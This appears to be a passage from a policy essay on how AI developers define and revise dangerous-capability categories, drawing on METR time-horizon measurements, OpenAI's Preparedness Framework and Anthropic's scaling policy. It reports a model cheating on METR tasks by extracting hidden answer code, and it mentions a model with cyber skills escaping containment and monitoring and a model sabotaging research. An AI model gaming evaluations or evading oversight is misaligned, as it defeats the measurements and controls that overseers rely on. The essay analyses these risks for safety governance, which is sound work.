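The same problem affects estimates for the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the margin of error for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. As a check, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the estimate because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit occasional failures on easy tasks. When most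 of the tasks are too easy, the assumed shape of the curve can affect the estimate as much as the model's results on the hard ones.

A link can also fail because testers can no longer run the old models. METR calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. METR found a doubling time since 2019 of 196 days with both the old and new sets of tasks, but the agreement is partly due to shared data, because both calculations used the old results for these three early models.

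Developers can reduce this problem by running their old models on draft versions of new tasks before withdrawing the models. They can also keep the models and the testing software for later. Outside testers can't do this unless developers continue to give them access to the old models.

Changes in tools and computing power are harder to deal with. A newer model may be able to use a web browser, work for days or share a task among many copies of itself. If testers hold it to the older model's limits, they will underestimate what it can do. If they remove the limits, its score will combine improvements in the model with the effects of better tools and more computing power. Testers could run the new model under the old limits to keep its score comparable with earlier ones, and again with the best available set-up to judge the danger. Ho and colleagues' index can't fully separate these effects,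 because many of its scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

Cheating has recently become another serious problem. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. If Sol cheats on an anchor task that older models solved honestly, the task no longer measures the same skill. Counting the attempt as a failure doesn't fully solve this, because Sol might have been able to do the task honestly.

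### Why linking can't repair a changed definition

Linking assumes that the old and new tests measure the same ability. The calculation still produces an answer if they don't. Suppose that three models take an old test of finding software flaws and a new test of staying hidden in a network, with these invented results:

| Model | Ability at finding flaws | Ability at staying hidden |
|---|---|---|
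| First | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but their averages are equal, so the calculated shift is zero and the tests appear to share a scale. A developer that joined them into one "cyber" series would be treating skill at staying hidden as skill at finding flaws. Testers can catch this by calculating the shift for each model separately, since large differences between models suggest that the tests measure different things. METR's January results show a much milder version of this.

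The same limit applies when a developer changes the wording of a threshold. Anthropic's AI research threshold could once have been read as meaning either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the rate of progress. No set of shared questions could convert a verdict on the first into a verdict on the second. Developers can rescore old models on the tasks that still count under the new definition, but this creates a new series with some earlier results rather than converting the old one.

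Linking several tests can't make them measure real work. Forecasters have used Epoch AI's index to extrapolate time horizons on METR's scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies chose and scored their tasks differently from METR. But even a perfect link between the index and METR's scale would not remove the gap if messy internal projects require abilities that neither measures well.

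Some of METR's November tasks require this kind of judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR staff graded the results. None of the evaluations was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Models of the same generation can complete week-long tasks when a computer can check the answer. If METR combined both kinds of task into one horizon, the figure would depend heavily on how many of each it included.

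## Deciding when to split, merge, add or retire a category

Double classification and linking show how a revision would change past results, but not whether a developer should make it. That depends on what the developer would do differently afterwards. A reasonable rule is to split a category when three conditions hold:

- The parts call for different action.
- Testers can measure each part separately.
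- The gain exceeds the cost of the extra tests, the added error and the broken series.

Separate ratings are useful for OpenAI's three tracked categories because a High rating leads to different action in each. OpenAI requires security controls for any model that reaches High in any of the three. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it requires those misuse safeguards as well and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against misalignment.

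To measure the parts of a category separately, testers need enough tasks or expert time to reach a conclusion about each one. The parts don't have to be statistically distinct.

The costs and gains fit into one formula:

net gain = safeguards saved − extra testing − (added chance of a miss × harm) − broken series

Suppose that a split would save a developer 10 units of needless safeguards, because a model that is dangerous in only one way would no longer need protections against both. The new tests cost 3 units, and missing a real danger would cost 100. The developer kept its results task by task, so the split doesn't break the series. If the split adds a 5% chance of missing the danger, the developer should go ahead:

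10 − 3 − (0.05 × 100) = 2

If it adds a 10% chance, the developer should not:

10 − 3 − (0.10 × 100) = −3

The break-even point is 7%. The savings on safeguards can be substantial. For example, Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 had a computing overhead of about 20%. But if the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, the break-even point would fall to 0.7%, and no developer could detect such a small added risk with a few dozen test tasks. Saving on safeguards is therefore a poor reason to split a category when the dangers are the gravest. A better reason is that a danger may go unnoticed within the broad category.

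### When a split adds error and when it removes it

Take the earlier "cyber" category, with ten tasks on finding flaws, ten on running attacks and a threshold of 14 passes out of 20. After a split, the threshold is 7 out of 10 for each half. Suppose that one model has an 80% chance of passing any task, while another has a 90% chance on flaw-finding tasks and a 40% chance on attack tasks. If each task is an independent attempt, the chances of missing the danger are:

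| Model | Combined test misses it | Flaw-finding test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 9% | 12% |
| Much better at finding flaws | 61% | 1% |

For the even model, the split adds about three percentage points of error, because luck matters more in a shorter test. The developer could remove this added error by writing ten more tasks for each half, but testing would cost more. For the uneven model, the split removes 60 points of error, so it is worthwhile even if it saves nothing on safeguards.

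Splitting a category is most useful when models perform unevenly across its two halves, which developers can check before changing anything. The broad category still works if successive models do about equally well on both halves, but if some do far better on one half, the category's score no longer shows how dangerous those models are.

### Merging, adding and retiring

Merging reverses the calculation. In the example, it would bring back 10 units of needless safeguards, save 3 units of testing and remove the added chance of a miss, so it would be worthwhile whenever that chance was above 7%.

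Any change also disrupts comparisons. If that disruption counts as a loss of 1 unit, splitting is worthwhile only when the added chance of a miss is below 6%, and merging only when it is above 8%. Between 6% and 8%, the developer should leave the categories alone. This margin makes a developer less likely to change a category and soon change it back, as the US Department of Labor did when it cut O*NET's list of occupations and restored much of the detail three years later.

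Two categories are good candidates for merging if they share tests, safeguards and a pathway to harm. A high correlation between models' scores in the two categories isn't enough, because a developer can end it by filtering one kind of knowledge out of the training data.

A developer should add a category when a credible pathway to severe harm falls outside the existing ones, and when finding the capability would change what the developer does. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model will gain the capability in the next year, that tests would catch it three times out of four, and that catching it would prevent 100 units of harm. The expected gain is

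0.04 × 0.75 × 100 = 3

so the category is worth up to 3 units of testing a year. Adding one breaks no existing series, but it does take up testers' time. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. It extended this to six months in 2024, because the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

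If nobody can measure a capability yet, the developer can put it in a lower tier and state what evidence would move it up. OpenAI's research categories don't fully do this. For autonomous replication, the potential response OpenAI lists is to make it a tracked category, but OpenAI doesn't specify a test result that would prompt that change.

There are three good reasons to retire a category: the pathway to harm is no longer credible, ordinary tools already give the same help, or another category covers the danger completely. A saturated test is not a good reason, and neither is a rival's release of an equally dangerous model. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements, provided it first judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains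 more protective than the rival. This is better than retiring the category because it leaves the threshold, and the record of which models have crossed it, intact.

Redefining a category amounts to retiring one and adding another, so a developer should have good reasons for both and give the new category a new name.

### How fine the categories should be

The right level of detail depends on what people will use the categories for.

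| Purpose | Suitable categories | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering safeguards | Separate wherever the protections differ | The developer needs to know which protection to add |
| Tracking trends | Few and broad, with a fixed core of tasks | Broad scores rest on more tasks and need fewer revisions |
| Comparing developers | Broad, with some shared tasks | Shared names alone don't make results comparable |
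| Legal duties | Broad harms | Legislators are slow to correct a narrow definition |
| Research | Fine and provisional | Mistakes are cheap to correct |

No single list suits all five purposes, but a developer could record its results in fine detail and report them at several levels. It would label each task with the skill involved, the kind of target and anything else that might matter later. The model that passed 13 of the 20 cyber tasks might have these results:

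| | Poorly defended targets | Well-defended targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Running attacks | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| All tasks | 8 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |

The developer can use this table to calculate the original "cyber" score, separate scores for flaws and attacks, and a score for well-defended targets only. If the developer changes its categories later, it can regroup the old results without retesting the model. The table also shows that the model never completed an attack on a well-defended target, which none of the broader scores would reveal.

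Such small groups of tasks support only weak conclusions. A model with a 39% chance of success on each task would fail all six of the hardest tasks about one time in twenty. The developer should therefore use these results to decide what to test next, rather than to set a threshold for each cell.

Developers also need to keep full records of what each model did, because they can't label tasks for distinctions they haven't thought of. Some dangers depend on combining skills, and only a task that requires the whole combination will measure them. If a developer can regroup its results freely, it can choose whichever grouping makes a model look safest, so it should fix the groups that trigger safeguards before it tests the model. Other groupings can then raise further concerns but can't cancel a warning from the fixed groups.

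The SOC and O*NET have a similar design, but AI developers would have to let one task count in several categories, so they could not calculate broad scores by simply adding up the narrow ones.

### Fixed dates or new evidence

Some official statisticians revise their classifications on fixed dates. For AI developers, fixed dates would mainly help by preventing a company from choosing to revise a category just as one of its models approached a threshold. Companies could also agree to revise at the same time, which would make their results easier to compare between revisions. But models can change a great deal before the next date, and a revision may fall due when nothing needs changing.

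OpenAI's compromise is to review its framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. It doesn't promise to publish the result of each review, so if the framework stays the same, outsiders can't tell whether a review found nothing wrong or never took place.

A developer can correct mistakes quickly if it revises its categories whenever new evidence justifies a change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and made some of the changes because people had found problems with its AI research threshold. But the most persuasive evidence often arrives with a powerful new model, when the developer has the most to lose from a strict category. Frequent changes also make comparisons over long periods less reliable.

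The two approaches can work together. A developer could add categories and tighten thresholds at any time, but loosen or remove them only on fixed dates. It could then respond quickly to a new danger but couldn't abandon an old commitment on short notice. Some corrections would have to wait, so the dates should be fairly close together, perhaps once a year.

### Threat models or abilities

Developers also have to decide whether to base categories on threat models or abilities. Categories based on threat models, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, relate closely to the decisions developers have to make and suggest where a safeguard could interrupt the steps to harm. Categories based on abilities, such as finding software flaws or planning a long task, are closer to what tests measure. An ability can also stay the same while the threats that depend on it change.

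Categories based on threat models and categories based on abilities both have serious weaknesses. Threat models multiply easily, and a list of known threats can miss a new one. With abilities, it is often unclear how a company should respond. For example, it can't stop its model from reading unfamiliar code without making the model useless to programmers.

OpenAI's cyber category shows why neither is enough. The company notes that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the systems that contain and monitor it, which would weaken OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. The same skills therefore contribute to both criminal attacks and the model's own escape.

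The better arrangement is to test abilities, attach safeguards to threat models, and publish a table showing which abilities contribute to which threats. The EU code already separates sources of risk from the risks themselves. If a new threat appears, a developer could add it to the table and reuse existing test results. Threat models should take priority where they conflict with ability categories, because these categories are meant to prevent harm rather than describe how models work.

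### Safety arguments instead of fixed levels

Anthropic now prefers not to specify in advance exactly which tests and safeguards a future model will need. Its policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model won't significantly increase the chance of catastrophe. The argument can draw on test results, monitoring, security and anything else relevant. OpenAI's framework is similarly flexible. Its lists of safeguards are examples rather than a checklist, and it requires an internal report on how well the chosen safeguards work.

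*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives Holden Karnofsky's personal reasons for the change, which he led at Anthropic. He thinks detailed lists of safeguards make sense when developers understand what should be on them, as they mostly do for current protections against misuse. For more capable models, he thinks a fixed list could require a lot of work for little safety, and could lead staff to follow its wording instead of its purpose. He would prefer a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, in which a company has some freedom in how it shows that its product is safe.

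This is a good argument against fixing the details too early. But Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence for concrete targets. He believes that Anthropic's models are much harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would have been without the old policy. Meeting that target took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment made the company's goal clear to all of them. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

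Safety arguments are also hard to compare. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. Even one company's arguments about successive models may rest on different evidence, so readers can't tell whether the danger has grown. A skilled writer can make a weak case sound convincing, particularly if the company making the argument also judges it.

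Developers still need categories when they use safety arguments. Anthropic's new approach replaces fixed tests and safeguards with these arguments, but it still has four thresholds, which determine when Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument and what the argument should cover. A developer could keep most of this approach's flexibility and still allow comparisons if every argument included results from a fixed core of tasks, reported in the same categories each time.

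### Revising a category to escape its consequences

All of these approaches are open to the objection that a developer can change a category when it doesn't like the result. The developer gets most of the savings from weaker safeguards, while most of the harm would fall on other people. In the earlier example, a split that added a 10% chance of missing a danger had a net cost of 3 units. A developer that counted only a fifth of the harm would see a net gain instead:

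10 − 3 − (0.10 × 20) = 5

It could honestly believe that it had weighed the costs and still make the wrong decision for everyone else.

Anthropic's rewrite shows that the worry is realistic. The old policy was widely understood to require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves if they crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting similar delays. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing such a threshold within two years. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

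One open purpose of the rewrite was therefore to avoid these consequences. Karnofsky argues that they would have been bad for safety, because other companies would have carried on while Anthropic fell behind. He also began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it, which weakens the suspicion that the company hurriedly dropped its lower AI research threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 was about to cross it. But his argument supports changing what Anthropic had promised to do at a threshold much more than it supports changing which capabilities the threshold covered.

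Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits instead of assuming that any looser commitment is dishonourable. He accepts some friction, though less than he faced. Williams and Freund also welcome revision, because they doubt that current frameworks will remain suitable as capabilities and risks grow. All three are right that a ban on revisions would preserve bad categories along with good ones. But outsiders can judge a revision on its merits only if they can see which verdicts it would change.

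The consequences of a category are not always obvious from its definition. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model that crosses the AI research threshold counts as "highly capable". The company must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when a model has this status. Its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors also depends on this status. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it merely offset a slowdown from other causes, a decision that could postpone these duties.

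Anthropic gave a substantive reason for that change, and its practical effect may be small. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, has been able to request an outside review regardless of the threshold. Still, a company that redefines a category should list every duty that depends on it, because readers may not find them all.

### Change logs and outside approval

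A public change log is the easiest protection to adopt. Anthropic promises to record every change to its policy, both on its website and in the document itself. Some evidence suggests that having to explain changes influences staff. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic's employees discussed altering certain safeguards, they often pointed out that they would have to justify the change in their next public report. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk but did not make every change impossible.

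But a log can leave out the information readers most need. The entry for Anthropic's largest revision, the February 2026 rewrite, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement. A more useful log would list each category the company split, merged, added, redefined or retired, with the reason for each change and its effect on the verdicts for recent models.

Outside approval would be stronger, because a developer couldn't make the change alone. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but the company's leadership appoints the group and can decide without it, though the board can reverse leadership's decisions. These checks may work well, but they are all part of each company's own governance.

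OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors that will work with the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. A similar group could also review changes to categories.

Good reviewers may be hard to find. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to people in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of damage, because the company couldn't easily defend itself without revealing secrets. Requiring approval for every small correction would make revisions very slow. It would be enough to require it for changes that loosen a threshold, remove a category or end a separate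 verdict, and let developers add categories and tighten thresholds without it.

### Parallel running and a freeze during assessment

Running the old and new categories in parallel would give outsiders the best evidence about a revision. The developer would publish verdicts under both for at least one new model, and preferably two. The stricter verdict would determine the safeguards, so the developer couldn't benefit from the change until the comparison was complete. This requires more testing, and it is less informative if both sets of tests are saturated. It also can't stop a developer from adopting a weak category, but it would show the weakness before the old category was dropped.

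A ban on changing categories while a model is under assessment would address the worst case, in which a company rewrites a category after seeing a bad result. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework while still assessing Astra, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI nevertheless applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra.

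A practical rule would tie each model to the version of the policy in force when its assessment began. New categories and stricter thresholds could still apply immediately, but looser thresholds would apply only to later models. A complete ban on revising the policy during assessments wouldn't work, because large developers nearly always have some model under assessment.

Companies could still get round this rule by revising a category before a formal assessment starts, since they often know roughly what their next model will be able to do. A notice period would help. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. If it published looser thresholds three months in advance, outsiders would have time to object. Karnofsky himself argues against waiting until the last moment to loosen a commitment, because other companies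 would learn that they could drop their own commitments as soon as those became inconvenient.

Tying models to versions and running categories in parallel would probably do the most good for the effort. Neither requires a new institution, and both produce evidence that outsiders can check. Outside approval would be even more valuable for major changes, once there are capable, independent reviewers.

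### The rule applied to three disputed categories

OpenAI's main responses to persuasion risks don't depend on a model crossing a threshold, so the persuasion category need not trigger safeguards. But there isn't a good case for retiring the category completely, because persuasion could still plausibly lead to harm that no other category in the Preparedness Framework covers. Keeping it in a lower tier would take little extra work, since OpenAI could reuse the assessment of harmful manipulation from its legal framework.

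Nuclear and biological weapons meet the conditions for a split. OpenAI can't fully study nuclear capability without classified information, and if a model showed dangerous nuclear capability, it would respond differently, by consulting the US government about stronger safeguards. Moving nuclear weapons to a research category was therefore reasonable, as long as OpenAI keeps looking for a way to test models for this capability. Anthropic's decision to remove nuclear weapons altogether is harder to justify. Anthropic would need to show that the danger was no longer credible, that ordinary tools gave the same help, or that another category covered it.

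There is a case for merging the AI research and misalignment categories, because some of the safeguards are the same. But at its AI research threshold, Anthropic also recommends protection against the most capable states and against malicious insiders, including the company's own chief executive. The two dangers can also require action at different times, since a model may be able to sabotage research before it can do much of it. Developers should therefore keep separate verdicts but link them. Once a model can do much of a company's research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety, so crossing the research threshold should automatically raise the standard of proof for the misalignment assessment.
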